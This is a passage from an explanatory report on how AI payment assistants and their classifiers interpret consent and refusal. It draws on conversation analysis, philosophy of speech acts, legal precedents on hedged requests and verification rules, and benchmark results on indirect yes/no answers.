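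None of the five is evidence of agreement. A user who repeats "£904?" has plainly heard the amount and may be appalled by it.

In Clark and Brennan (1991), *Grounding in Communication*, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car, and she replies, "have a car?" Clark and Brennan conclude that he has not yet managed to ask his question, because part of it did not get through. Similarly, the bank assistant's user has lost track of the fee, so the assistant has not fully managed to propose a payment of £904. At most, "sounds fine" accepts the part of the proposal that the user took in. This is a better argument for classifying the reply as "unclear" than the tone of "I guess", and it holds even if the user is entirely happy with the rest.

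Acknowledgements cause the most trouble for a consent classifier because the same words can also express agreement. In *Discourse as an Interactional Achievement*, the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff examined "uh huh", "yeah", "right" and similar responses in recordings that included calls to a radio show. One caller announces that she has a question, then spends many sentences describing a street corner, a passing taxi and a taxi rank. The host repeatedly says "mm hm", and twice says "right". He is passing up his turn so that she can continue, not agreeing with anything, so Schegloff calls such responses "continuers".

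Schegloff also explains why people still take continuers for understanding, and even for agreement. A listener who had trouble understanding could have used the turn to say so, and passing it up suggests there was no trouble. People also often query what they have just heard before disagreeing with it, so a listener who queries nothing seems to have no objection. Both inferences are reasonable guesses, but the listener may be bored, polite or waiting for the end. He writes that such responses at best claim understanding "rather than showing it".

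He makes an exception for responses that follow a yes/no question, where "yeah" can be a full answer. A classifier therefore needs to know what the user was responding to. Suppose a voice assistant reads out the payee, the amount and the fee, and the user says "okay" after each. If the assistant then asks "Shall I go ahead?", only what the user says next can answer that question. A written message that asks the question first and then explains the fee creates the same problem, because "okay" could be a response to either part. The Echo in Portland interpreted some speech as the word "right" and accepted it as confirmation, but people often say "right" without confirming anything.

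"I understand" is a longer acknowledgement. People can say it mistakenly or just to move things along, as they do when they click "OK" on a computer message that baffles them. If a gate requires understanding, the assistant could ask how much will leave the account and have code compare the answer with 904. This needs almost no interpretation, but it does take effort, and Clark and Brennan say that people keep their joint effort in a conversation as low as they can. They settle for weak evidence of understanding when little is at stake. Clark and Schaefer note that callers to directory enquiries set a higher standard, because a nearly correct telephone number is useless. A rent payment similarly calls for stronger evidence than gossip does.

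In conversation, a verbal reply can also reveal a misunderstanding in time for the speaker to correct it, and a gate can remove that safeguard. In another of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, a man asks who "evaluates" a property and hears that the surveyor does. The answer shows him that he was misunderstood, so he says "no" and explains that he meant who decides the asking price. If a gate responds to a misread "okay" by paying at once, the user can discover the mistake only after the £904 is gone.

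### Refusing without saying "no"

The recordings also show that people agree and refuse in very different ways. *Just say no?* (Kitzinger and Frith, 1999) used this finding to criticise date-rape prevention courses that taught young women to refuse sex with a clear, unexplained "no". In the research it reviewed on everyday invitations and requests, acceptances tend to be quick and plain, and often overlap with the end of the invitation. Refusals usually contain some mixture of a delay, a word like "well", something kind and an excuse. One woman, invited to dinner on Saturday, waits 0.4 seconds and says, "Well, it'd be great but we promised Carol already."

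Her reply is clearly not an acceptance, even though it doesn't contain "no". Often a fragment of a reply is enough to signal a refusal. People who have just invited someone start to expect a refusal after about two-tenths of a second of silence, and many then improve the offer or suggest an excuse for the other person. Even "yeah" can work as a refusal. In one recording, somebody asks a friend to make a phone call that night, hears a drawn-out "yeah", and responds with a pleading "Please".

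Kitzinger and Frith also ran focus groups with 58 female school and university students. The women described a bare "no" as rude, arrogant or foolish, and said they preferred to soften a refusal or give a reason, such as feeling ill. So their refusals followed the ordinary pattern. Kitzinger and Frith conclude that a man who claims not to have understood such a refusal is making a self-interested excuse, since he turns down invitations the same way himself.

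Kitzinger and Frith's argument has gaps, which they mostly acknowledge. The women in their focus groups were talking about refusals, and the recorded refusals came from ordinary social life. Kitzinger and Frith knew of no research that had recorded sexual refusals as they happened. Their method also can't show what a speaker wanted, only how the listener responded. Their focus groups included no men, but O'Byrne and colleagues (2006) later held two with young men and found support for the claim that young men understand indirect refusals too, although the sample was small.

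A bank user has less reason to be tactful with software than with a friend, so they may refuse a payment more bluntly. When people do carry over their habits from conversation, acceptances tend to be easy for a classifier to recognize, but refusals often open with something pleasant. "That'd be great, but I'm a bit short this week" begins like an acceptance. Signs of reluctance may also be lost before the reply reaches the classifier. Conversation analysts time pauses to a tenth of a second and write down every "um", but speech-to-text software often leaves these out, so the friend's reluctant "yeah" would reach the classifier as a plain "yeah".

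The point about excuses carries over as well, though it applies to the operator. A classifier gains nothing from misreading a refusal, but a company that earns a fee on each payment does. If its assistant correctly takes "maybe next week" as a no when it offers a customer an appointment, the company can't plausibly plead that the phrase was too subtle when the customer was declining a payment. (Courts have had to decide how far police officers may plead the same about suspects who ask for a lawyer in hedged words.)

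### Three accounts of consent

People who agree on what the user said, meant and felt may still disagree about whether the user consented, because there are at least three accounts of what consent is.

On one account, consent is a state of mind. The user consents by being willing for the payment to go through, and words are only evidence of that willingness. This explains why a "yes" said in confusion seems worthless. But it also implies that a user who silently wants the rent paid has consented before anyone asks, which gives the bank a permission it cannot know about.

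On another account, consent is a communicative act. The user consents by doing something that counts as giving permission, such as answering "yes" to a clear question, whatever they privately feel. Other people can then rely on what the user said. The drawback is that a person can consent to something they don't want.

On the third account, the act must also achieve uptake, meaning that the listener recognises it as consent. This fits the idea that permission is something one person gives to another. But it means a listener can prevent someone from consenting by not paying attention.

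The accounts lead to different conclusions in the following case. The bank's assistant works by telephone and asks, "Shall I pay £904 to your landlord now?" The user is in a dispute about repairs and doesn't want to pay, but a flatmate is listening, so the user deliberately says, "Yes, go ahead." The line crackles as the user speaks, and the assistant receives only noise.

If consent is a state of mind, the correct label is "refused", or at least not "consented", because the user is unwilling. If it is a communicative act, the correct label is "consented". If it needs uptake, no consent has happened yet, and the correct label is "unclear". A classifier that receives only noise should return "unclear" on any of these accounts. But even if an auditor later obtains a clean recording from the user's handset and a frank explanation from the user, the auditor can't say whether "unclear" was an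 error without choosing an account.

For most payments, the communicative act is the best target, because a bank can't observe willingness and customers need to know which of their words will authorize a payment. The customer's state of mind still matters when they ask for the money back, or when the bank has reason to suspect they were pressured. Whether uptake should matter at all is more disputed.

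### If nobody recognises the refusal

The idea of uptake comes from Austin, who wrote that he could not be said to have warned an audience unless it heard him and took his words in a certain sense. Otherwise he had only tried to warn it.

The philosopher Rae Langton applied this to refusal in *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993), as part of an argument that pornography can silence women. She compared them to an actor who sees a real fire and shouts a warning from the stage, which the audience takes for part of the play. He says the right words and means them, but fails to warn anyone. A woman may likewise say "no" to sex and mean it. If the man recognises her refusal and ignores it, she has refused, though without the effect she wanted. If he has learned to treat "no" as part of a sexual game and doesn't recognise a refusal, on Langton's view she has not managed to refuse. Langton called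 this illocutionary disablement. Jennifer Hornsby gave the argument a more general basis, which she and Langton developed together in *Free Speech and Illocution* (1998). On their account, speech acts rely on reciprocity, which is people's readiness to recognise what others are trying to do with their words.

Daniel Jacobson objected in 1995 that this has an ugly consequence. If the woman did not refuse, then the man did not act against a refusal, and his failure to listen seems to have improved his position. Alexander Bird argued in *Illocutionary Silencing* (2002) that refusing does not require uptake. Ordinary speech gives this view some support. "I refused, but he didn't realise" is a normal sentence, whereas "I warned him, but he never heard me" sounds a little odd, so refusal may need less from the listener than warning does.

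Hornsby and Langton replied to Jacobson that failing to refuse is not the same as consenting. Whether or not the woman refused, she did not consent, so the man still commits rape. This answers the objection about the man's guilt, but Hornsby and Langton still hold that she did not refuse, which many people will find hard to accept when she clearly said "no".

Quill Kukla extended the argument in *Performative Force, Convention, and Discursive Injustice* (2014). On Kukla's account, a listener's response can turn a speech act into a different one. In Kukla's example, a woman manages a mostly male factory floor. She is entitled to give orders and words them as orders, but the workers take them as requests, and that response turns them into requests. Something similar could happen to a bank user who types "hold on, what's the fee?" as an instruction to stop, if the system treats the message only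 as a question, answers it and then makes the payment.

The dispute is partly empirical, because disablement requires a listener who sincerely fails to recognise the refusal. If Kitzinger and Frith are right, such men are rare, and most who claim to have misunderstood a refusal understood it. A classifier can miss a refusal and has no motive to pretend, so Langton's case may describe some classifiers better than it describes men.

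Suppose a user refuses a payment, the classifier returns "consented", and the gate treats that label as final. For Jacobson and Bird, the user still refused, even though the gate treats the label as final, so the label was false and the bank moved the money against the user's stated wishes. For Langton and Hornsby, the system also took away the user's ability to refuse, because it was the only listener that mattered and it failed to recognise the refusal. Asking the user to speak more clearly doesn't restore that ability if the classifier's reading is still final. The user needs another way to refuse, such as a cancel button that code reads directly. Kukla's account suggests that the log will compound the wrong by presenting the user as someone who authorised the payment.

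Hornsby and Langton reply to Jacobson that the absence of a refusal is not consent. So even if the uptake view implies that there was no refusal when the system registered none, an operator can't use this to claim consent. For the same reason, the false consent rate should count everyone who did not consent, including those who said nothing clear, and not only those who succeeded in refusing.

The uptake view can still distort the figures if an operator applies it to consent. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users clearly say yes and 100 do not consent. The classifier returns "unclear" for 90 of the 900 and "consented" for 10 of the 100. If consent is a communicative act, the missed consent rate and the false consent rate are both 10%. If consent requires recognition by the bank's own system, the 90 unrecognised users never consented. With the same classifier outputs and the same complaints from users,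 the missed consent rate falls to zero, as it would for any classifier, however bad, and the false consent rate falls to 10 out of 190, or about 5.3%.

Austin himself offers a way to avoid this. He thought a judge who heard what was said should be able to decide which illocutionary act the speaker performed. That is hard to reconcile with a strict demand for uptake by the actual listener, but it suggests a sensible standard, that the user performed the act a competent listener would have recognised from the words and their context. By that standard, the telephone user consented despite the crackle on the line, and a user who said "that'd be great, but I'm a bit short this week" refused, whatever label the classifier returned.

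## How have courts and regulators limited those who interpret consent?

A competent listener would often know what a speaker meant, but the actual listener may prefer a different answer. A detective wants the interview to continue, and a phone company wants the customer to switch, yet each decides, at least at first, what the other person's words meant. Courts and regulators have dealt with this conflict of interest for decades by requiring people to speak clearly, making the interpreter prove that consent existed, having an outsider interpret the words, and listing words that the interpreter may not reinterpret.

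### Requiring clear words

In the United States, police must stop questioning a suspect in custody who has clearly asked for a lawyer. The Supreme Court set that rule in 1981, and in *Davis v. United States* (1994) it had to decide what should happen when the request is unclear. Naval investigators were questioning a sailor, Robert Davis, about a murder. He had agreed to talk without a lawyer, but about ninety minutes later he said, "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer." The agents asked whether he was requesting one, and he said he was not. After a short break, they reminded him of his rights and continued questioning him for another hour, until he asked for a lawyer.

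All nine justices upheld his conviction, and five of them set a general rule that a suspect must ask for a lawyer clearly enough for a reasonable officer in the circumstances to understand the request. Otherwise, officers may keep questioning him without asking what he meant, although Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's majority opinion said that asking was good police practice.

The main argument for the rule is predictability. Officers have to decide on the spot whether to stop, and a court may throw out a confession if they decide wrongly. If any mention of a lawyer ended the interview, police would also lose interviews with suspects who were willing to talk. O'Connor conceded that suspects who are frightened or speak poorly might fail to ask clearly. In her view, their main protection was the warning beforehand that they have a right to a lawyer.

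The other four justices would have required officers to ask. On their view, an unclear mention of a lawyer should suspend questions about the crime until the officers know what the suspect wants. Suppose 100 suspects say "maybe I should talk to a lawyer" and 60 of them want one. The majority's rule wrongly continues 60 interviews, and a rule that always stops wrongly ends 40. Asking would get most of them right if suspects answered honestly, and in Davis's case it took one question. (A frightened suspect may give the answer that the detective seems to want.)

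A suspect who agrees to talk without a lawyer has consented to questioning, and asking for a lawyer withdraws that consent. The Davis rule treats an unclear withdrawal as no withdrawal, which makes police less likely to overlook real consent but more likely to assume consent that the suspect has withdrawn. A bank that adopted the same rule would treat "pay my rent" as standing consent and pay unless the user clearly said stop. It would then release £904 if the user replied, "Sounds fine I guess, what was the fee again?" A bank that paid only on a clear yes would hold the payment. Requiring clear words therefore protects the user only when the requirement applies to giving consent.

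American law often requires a refusal to be explicit. In Berghuis v. Thompkins (2010), a suspect stayed almost silent for nearly three hours, then answered "yes" when a detective asked whether he prayed for God to forgive him for the shooting. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that he had not invoked his right to remain silent, because he never said he was invoking it. It also held that he had waived the right by answering.

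A Louisiana case became notorious because one judge read a suspect's words so narrowly. Police had interviewed Warren Demesme twice about alleged sexual misconduct with minors. He denied it and said, in the version printed in the ABA Journal's *Did suspect ask for a 'lawyer dog' or a 'lawyer, dawg'?*, "so why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". ("Dog", or "dawg", is slang for addressing a friend.) His lawyer tried to have his statement thrown out and lost in two courts. The Louisiana Supreme Court's order itself, in *State v. Demesme* (2017), consists of the words "Writ denied", which means only that the court declined to take the case.

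Justice Scott Crichton was the only justice to give reasons. He wrote that Demesme's "ambiguous and equivocal reference to a 'lawyer dog'" did not invoke the right to counsel, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) reported. He didn't explain whether the doubt came from "dog" or from the phrases "if y'all think I did it" and "why don't you". Demesme was speaking, so someone else chose the punctuation, and a comma before "dog" would have removed the first doubt.

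*Cops and Robbers* (Tiersma and Solan, 2004) argues that courts apply different standards to police officers and to the people they search or question. When an officer asks to search someone's bag, many people hear an indirect command because the officer has a badge and a gun, but courts usually treat the words as a request that the person was free to decline. When a suspect tentatively asks for a lawyer, courts often conclude that he did not really ask. Tiersma and Solan call this "selective literalism" because courts consider the circumstances in some cases and ignore them in others.

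Both readings favour the police, though different legal questions may justify each rule separately. The validity of a consent search depends on whether the person agreed voluntarily, while the Davis rule is meant to give officers a workable instruction. Tiersma and Solan's linguistic analysis of judgments can expose the inconsistency but can't establish how often it changes a result. A developer could measure the same bias in a classifier by giving it matched replies, such as "I guess so" and "I guess not", and comparing how often it accepts each.

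### Making the reader prove it

European data-protection law puts the risk of unclear consent on the company that relies on that consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7(1), the company must be able to show that the person consented.

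Orange România, a mobile phone company, tested how much proof that takes. Its contracts from March 2018 contained a clause in which customers agreed to let the company copy and keep their identity documents. The company had ticked the box beside the clause before the customers signed. Romania's data-protection authority fined it, and a Bucharest court asked the EU's highest court what counts as valid consent. (The contracts predated the GDPR's start by two months, so the judges interpreted the older directive as well.)

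In *Orange România SA v ANSPDCP* (2020), Orange argued that its sales staff had explained the copying of customers' identity documents and ticked the consent box only after customers agreed aloud. If so, the staff were doing an intent classifier's job by listening to the customer and recording a label. The Court of Justice of the EU held that neither the tick nor the signature was enough by itself to prove consent. Without other evidence, nobody could tell whether the customers had read and understood the clause about copying. The Court left the final assessment of the facts to the Romanian judges.

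Orange also made refusing harder than agreeing by requiring customers who objected to the copying to fill in an extra form. According to SCL's *CJEU* (2020), a British technology-law society's report on the ruling, the Court held that such a requirement could unduly affect customers' freedom to refuse, and that consent could also be invalid if the company misled them about whether they could get a contract without consenting.

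A bank whose only evidence of consent is a log entry reading "consented" is in the same position as Orange, because the entry records the conclusion of the bank's own system. To show consent, the bank would need the user's reply and the question it answered. This is a reason to keep such records for AI systems too.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing or evenly balanced, because the company then loses. This gives the company a reason to ask clearly and discourages it from recording consent that nobody gave. It also means that some real consent goes unrecognized, since some of Orange's customers may have willingly agreed in person without leaving a record. This hurts the company first, and later inconveniences customers when the company makes them tick more boxes to protect itself.

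Proof of what someone consented to also comes after the company has acted, when the mistake may be hard to reverse. A regulator can order a company to destroy a photocopy, but a bank that loses a dispute over consent may have to recover money that has already gone to someone else.

### Letting somebody else listen

In the 1990s, some American phone companies switched people to their own service without permission, a practice known as slamming. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, processed 20,154 slamming complaints in 1998. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Verification of orders for telecommunications service* requires a company to get both the customer's authorisation and separate verification of it before submitting a switch.

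The company can verify a switch in several ways, including a signed letter. If it uses a third party to confirm the switch by phone, section 64.1120 sets these conditions:

- Neither the phone company nor its marketing agent may own, manage, control or direct the verifier.
- The verifier may have no financial incentive to confirm switches.
- The verifier must work in a separate location, and a salesperson who sets up a three-way call must leave the line once the verifier joins.
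- The verifier must use the language of the sales call and may not market the company's services.
- The verifier must record the whole conversation, and the company must keep the recording for at least two years.
- An automated verifier must let the customer speak to a live person at any time.

Each of these conditions addresses a different way a reading can go wrong. The ban on incentives permits a flat fee per call but not a bonus for each confirmed switch. Removing the salesperson from the line makes it harder to coach the customer. The recording lets a third reader check the other two, but it captures only the verification, not the sales pitch before it.

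In 2019, the FCC used such recordings against a company called USTLD. Fifteen customers had complained that USTLD switched them without permission, and the company replied that independent verifiers had confirmed every switch. The FCC reviewed the recordings and found that USTLD had still broken the rules. FCC staff pointed out that switching companies differs from "merely making changes" to a customer's service. A customer can say yes to "changes" without agreeing to leave their phone company, so an independent verifier is little help if the question is vague.

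An outside verifier can also confirm consent that rests on a lie. In 2020 the FCC upheld a complaint from a woman who had been falsely told by a telemarketer that her phone company, Verizon, had gone out of business. Anyone who believed that would give a verifier a clear and honest yes. Since 2018 the FCC's rules have invalidated any authorisation that the seller obtained through a material misrepresentation.

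Slamming complaints are now rare, but verification may have contributed little to this. In a statement on its 2025 proposals, the FCC attributed much of the decline to changes in technology and in what customers buy, since most now have one service for both local and long-distance calls. It proposed replacing the detailed conditions with a requirement for "procedures reasonably designed" to verify consent, according to JSI's *FCC Proposes Modernizing Slamming and Truth-in-Billing Rules*. The proposal appears not to have become a final rule by December 2026, so the detailed conditions still apply.

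A bank that runs its own permission checker would fail the first condition, because it controls the checker. It could still meet most of the others by not training the checker to complete more payments, showing it the user's own words instead of the acting agent's summary, and letting it ask the user a question that the agent did not write. As with requiring two readers to agree, the drawback is more missed consents, because some customers who want to switch hang up before the second conversation ends.

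### Words that always count

American companies generally need people's consent to send them automated calls and texts. In 2015 the FCC ruled that people could withdraw that consent in any reasonable way that clearly expressed their wish, and that companies could not insist on their own method. Companies then had to interpret replies such as "leave me alone", though many would have preferred to keep texting.

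A 2024 FCC order settled the easiest cases by listing seven expressions that always revoke consent when someone texts them in reply: "stop", "quit", "end", "revoke", "opt out", "cancel" and "unsubscribe" (Federal Register, 2024). The FCC chose standard words so that automated systems could process them. Other wording could also count. According to the law firm BCLP, if a dispute arose, the sender could explain why the wording was not a reasonable way to revoke consent, and the FCC or a court would consider all the circumstances.

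This design lets code handle most refusals and leaves only the unusual ones to judgement. A word list is also safer for refusals than for consent, because a wrong match on "stop" makes the person miss some messages, while a wrong match on Kang and colleagues' list of agreeing words could allow an irreversible action.

Missing a message can still be serious. The 2024 rules would have made one "stop" end every kind of automated message that needs consent, including fraud alerts, even if the person only wanted to end payment reminders. Everyone agreed that "stop" was a refusal, but they disagreed about which messages it covered. The FCC repeatedly delayed that requirement and then replaced it. Under rules in force since 25 November 2026, a company may treat a "stop" sent in reply to an informational message as covering only that category of message. A "stop" sent in reply to marketing still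 ends all marketing from that company.

The new rules also weaken the standard for other wording. A company may now require people to refuse through one or more of three methods: an automated option during a call, the listed words in reply to a text, or a website or phone number that it provides. If it clearly discloses the required method in the call or text, it may ignore refusals that arrive any other way, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. Companies that don't require a particular method must still honour any reasonable refusal.

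The FCC gave its reasons in a September 2026 draft of the order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026). Banks had complained about the cost of building systems to recognise unusual refusals, and other companies about having to process them by hand. One industry group alleged that some people deliberately avoided the simple instructions and used ambiguous phrases in order to sue. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents consumers, also supported exclusive methods if they were easy, automated and clearly disclosed.

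The complaint about cost is weaker now that a language model can interpret "leave me alone" for a fraction of a penny, though companies would still be liable for its mistakes. A company that accepts only the listed words may lawfully keep messaging someone who has refused in plain English. This is close to the disablement Langton described, except that the company must tell people which words will work.

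### Who pays for the errors

The table treats continued questioning or texting after an unrecognised refusal as a false consent.

| Device | Error it reduces | Error it increases | Who bears the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear words required to refuse | Missed consent: police stop although the suspect was willing to talk | False consent: questioning continues after a hesitant request for a lawyer | Suspects, especially frightened or inarticulate ones |
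| Burden of proof on the reader | False consent: the company records agreement that nobody gave | Missed consent: real agreement that left no evidence | The company, then customers who face more forms |
| Independent verifier | False consent caused by the seller's interest in a yes | Missed consent: willing customers who abandon the second conversation | The company that loses the sale, and those customers |
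| Fixed words plus a reasonableness standard | False consent: the company ignores a clear "stop" | Missed consent: a "stop" blocks messages that the person wanted | People who miss a useful message |
| Fixed words alone | Missed consent: the company misreads a remark as a refusal | False consent: messages continue after a refusal in other words | People who refuse in their own words |

The last two rows share the same seven expressions but have opposite effects on refusals that use other words. The November 2026 change reversed who loses when a reply is not on the list.

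A bank could combine the more protective versions of these rules. Code would halt a pending payment whenever the user typed "stop" or "cancel", and any other sign of reluctance would put it on hold. Only a clear yes to a stated amount and payee would release it, and the bank would have to produce that exchange if the user later disputed the payment. The system would miss consent more often, and some users would pay their rent late because they answered "go on then" and had to confirm again.

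How well the bank balances false consents against missed ones will probably depend on which errors it pays for. If it must refund disputed payments when it cannot prove consent, it loses money on false consents and loses fees and customers on missed ones, so it has a reason to reduce both. If its terms make silence or hesitation count as agreement, the user pays for the false consents, and the bank gains little from a more accurate classifier.

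## How accurately can machines tell yes from no and from neither?

A bank that pays for its classifier's mistakes needs to know how many to expect. Few researchers have tested machines on consent, but many have tested them on two similar tasks: sorting customers' requests into categories and working out whether an answer means yes or no. Machines do both well when people speak plainly, but much worse when an answer is vague, which is also when human readers disagree.

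### From words to a label

An ordinary intent classifier has a fixed list of intents, such as "check balance" or "report a lost card". It scores how well each intent fits the user's message and picks the highest-scoring one. If that score is below a threshold, the system uses a fallback, such as asking again or passing the user to a person. In a consent gate, the list may contain only "consented" and "refused", with "unclear" as the fallback.

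The scores usually add up to 1, which makes the fallback hard to get right. A classifier with two intents has to split that total between them even if the user writes "my sister's visiting on Friday", and it may well split it 95 to 5. Developers therefore often add a separate label for out-of-scope messages, which fit none of the intents.

From about 2019, the standard way to build such a classifier was to fine-tune a small language model on thousands of messages labelled by people. Prompting a large language model is a newer method and needs no labelled examples. The prompts in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describe the task, list the intents, define the out-of-scope label, include the preceding turns and specify the output format.

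Two older benchmarks shaped this research. CLINC150, from 2019, has 150 intents from ten domains and a set of out-of-scope messages. BANKING77 covers only banking but makes finer distinctions, with 13,083 messages in 77 categories, according to *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026). Researchers later found mislabelled messages in BANKING77, so a classifier's correct answer can be scored as an error.

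Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, compared the two methods on CLINC150. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, and prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, without giving it any examples. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 89.1% for RoBERTa and 88.5% for Haiku. Converting their percentages into counts shows that the errors were very different:

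| | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope messages given a listed intent (of 1,000) | 419 | 144 |
| In-scope messages given a wrong label (of 4,500) | 180 | 486 |
| Median time per message | 2.4 ms | 981 ms |

When a system assigns a listed intent to a message that fits none, it acts on a request nobody made, which resembles false consent. Haiku did this about a third as often as the other model. But it made nearly three times as many errors on ordinary requests, although Rodrigues and Vas describe the two models' accuracy there as "comparable". Judging from their other scores, about two-thirds of those errors were wrong choices from the list, which would have led to a wrong action rather than another question.

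Prompting also had advantages with new intents and noisy speech. When Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on half of the intents and tested it on the other half, it scored 0% because it could only return labels from its training. Haiku scored about 94% on both halves. With noise as loud as the voice, Haiku correctly classified 92.5% of 120 synthesised utterances, compared with 80% for a simple classifier based on word counts.

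Recognising a plain yes or no in free text seems nearly solved. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark in which language models judge whether sentences are grammatical, uses Haiku 4.5 to interpret the few answers that don't start with "yes" or "no". A check of about 50 of these interpretations per language found no mistakes. However, other models wrote the answers. Haiku also had to choose between "yes" and "no", so the check couldn't show whether it recognises an answer that is neither.

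### Answers without a yes or a no

People often answer a yes/no question without saying "yes" or "no". Louis, Roth and Radlinski (2020), in *I'd rather just go to bed*, searched a collection of film dialogue and found 6,327 yes/no questions with replies. Only 53% of the replies were direct answers, even counting "okay" and "maybe". Customers probably answer "Shall I pay £904 to your landlord now?" directly more often than that, but some will say "go on then" or "I get paid on Friday".

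Louis and colleagues built a dataset called Circa to study indirect answers to yes/no questions. They wrote ten everyday situations, such as two colleagues leaving work on a Friday, and crowd workers wrote yes/no questions to fit them. Other workers then answered the questions without using "yes", "no" or similar words. Nobody told them which meaning to convey, so some answers were vague, as in real conversation. Five more workers read each of the 34,268 question-answer pairs and chose how the questioner would interpret the answer. A label needed at least three of the five votes.

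The table shows the best model's scores on the six main labels. The model is a fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model similar to RoBERTa. F1 combines how many of a label's cases the model finds with how often it is right when it uses that label, and a perfect score is 1.

| Label | Example | Share of pairs | Model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Asked about pets: "My cat just turned one year old" | 42.3% | 0.90 |
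| No | Asked about having a house: "We are in a 9th floor apartment" | 31.6% | 0.87 |
| Yes, with conditions | Asked about drum solos: "When someone's a master" | 7.5% | 0.90 |
| Probably yes | Asked about mysteries: "I have a few that I like" | 3.6% | 0.52 |
| Probably no | Asked about a fishing trip: "It's supposed to rain" | 3.4% | 0.18 |
| In the middle | Asked if the week was good: "It was the same as always" | 1.9% | 0.41 |

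The model's overall accuracy was 84.8%, mainly because clear answers are common. It labelled most of the "probably no" answers as "no", which would do little harm in a consent gate, since either label blocks the payment. Mistakes on "probably yes" matter more. Louis and colleagues also tried a simpler scheme that merges "probably yes" into "yes" and "probably no" into "no". It raised accuracy to 88.2%, and the share of pairs on which all five workers agreed rose from 49% to 71%. But a bank using this scheme couldn't distinguish "sounds fine I guess" from a clear yes.

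The model was also less accurate in situations it had not trained on. With the simpler labels, its accuracy fell to about 82% when the held-out situation was a friend buying a flat or changing jobs. A classifier tested only on small talk may therefore be less accurate when a bank uses it.

### More languages and real conversations

Wang, Hossain and colleagues (2023) later tried the task on harder material in *Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages*, collecting between 300 and 600 question-answer pairs in each of eight languages, including Hindi, Korean and Spanish. Using only the labels yes, no and middle, their best fine-tuned models reached F1 scores of 0.49 to 0.63. Their "yes" answers were wrong 31% to 47% of the time, depending on the language, and the Hindi model identified only 3% of the middle cases.

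In 2023, Wang and colleagues' small trained models beat ChatGPT on a sample of 30 pairs per language. That comparison is now out of date, because language models have improved a great deal. *Interpreting Answers to Yes-No Questions in Dialogues from Multiple Domains* (2024) extended the task to film scripts, tennis interviews and airline customer service, and presented a training method that adapts quickly to a new kind of dialogue. It described indirect answers as challenging even for large language models.

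Telephone calls show how much people rely on context. *Disentangling Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Real Conversations* (Sanagavarapu, Singaraju and colleagues, 2022) used Switchboard, a collection of 1,155 transcribed calls. Earlier researchers had tagged each utterance with its function, such as asking a yes/no question. Of 5,846 yes/no questions, 43.5% got an indirect answer. Annotators first labelled each answer after seeing only the question and the next turn. Different annotators then labelled it with three turns of context on each side.

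When annotators saw more of the conversation, the share of answers they labelled "middle" fell from 28.0% to 14.9%. About 7% of the changed labels went from yes or probably yes to no or probably no. For example, one man, asked whether his university was local, said that it was "within the state", which annotators took as a yes. Two turns later he added that it wasn't necessarily local, and they changed the label to no. A consent gate that releases payment after the first reply would miss such a correction. Even with the context, the best model reached an F1 of only 0.46 on five labels.

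The annotators agreed closely in both rounds, but other projects have found less agreement. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (Winkler, Blaschke and Plank, 2026) measured it with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Two experts scored 0.53 when labelling film and television subtitles with six labels, and 0.70 on a version with only yes and no. Most of their disagreements concerned the labels between yes and no, where a consent classifier would also have to decide whether to ask again.

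The datasets barely test how models handle the acknowledgements that Schegloff studied. When Sanagavarapu and colleagues selected indirect answers, they treated every reply containing "right", "sure" or "uh huh" as a direct answer and discarded it, and Circa's workers had to avoid such words. A model could therefore do well on both datasets and still mistake a "right" that means "go on" for one that means "I agree", though users will often say both to voice assistants.

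### How current models do

By 2024, large language models could interpret short written exchanges about as accurately as ordinary human readers. Korde and Resnik (2025), in *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*, repeated an earlier test in which the task is to judge whether an indirect answer means yes or no. With five worked examples in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 89.0% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 84.9%. Crowd workers in the original test averaged 86%.

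Korde and Resnik don't treat this as proof that the problem is solved, because they found questionable entries in the answer key. In one, a person asks whether another has found a new school for the children and hears, "We're still shopping around." The key counts that as a yes. A model that read the reply correctly would lose a point, so differences of a few percentage points between models near the top of the table mean little.

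Korde and Resnik also found that a small change in wording could make a model look useless. Three of the original prompts told the model to finish a text but didn't mention yes or no. The model Command R+ scored about 1% on these, almost entirely because it didn't produce a usable answer. When they asked it to finish the text "with yes or no", it scored about 79%. A well-built gate blocks the payment when the label is unusable, so a badly worded prompt would mostly make the gate miss consents.

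Newer models still do poorly on real speech. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) gave models an exchange and asked whether a statement the speaker had implied was true or false. On 144 written exchanges, some of them from Circa, GPT-5.4 with reasoning got 81% right, compared with 91% for people. On 50 excerpts from Switchboard calls, people got 78% right and the best model, Llama 3.3, got 60%. The other leading models did worse than guessing.

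The same experiment tested whether models detect when a speaker takes back an implication, as a bank user does by typing "actually wait" after "sounds fine". A model passed if it identified the implication and then became less confident in it after the retraction. On the phone excerpts, the best model passed 40% of the time and people 72%. GPT-5.4 kept its interpretation 96% of the time when the next remark was irrelevant, but adjusted correctly to a retraction only 32% of the time. The method may explain part of this gap, because Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues estimated GPT-5.4's confidence from only ten answers per item, too few to reveal a small change. Even so, the low score on retractions is another reason to let code catch words such as "wait" and "stop".

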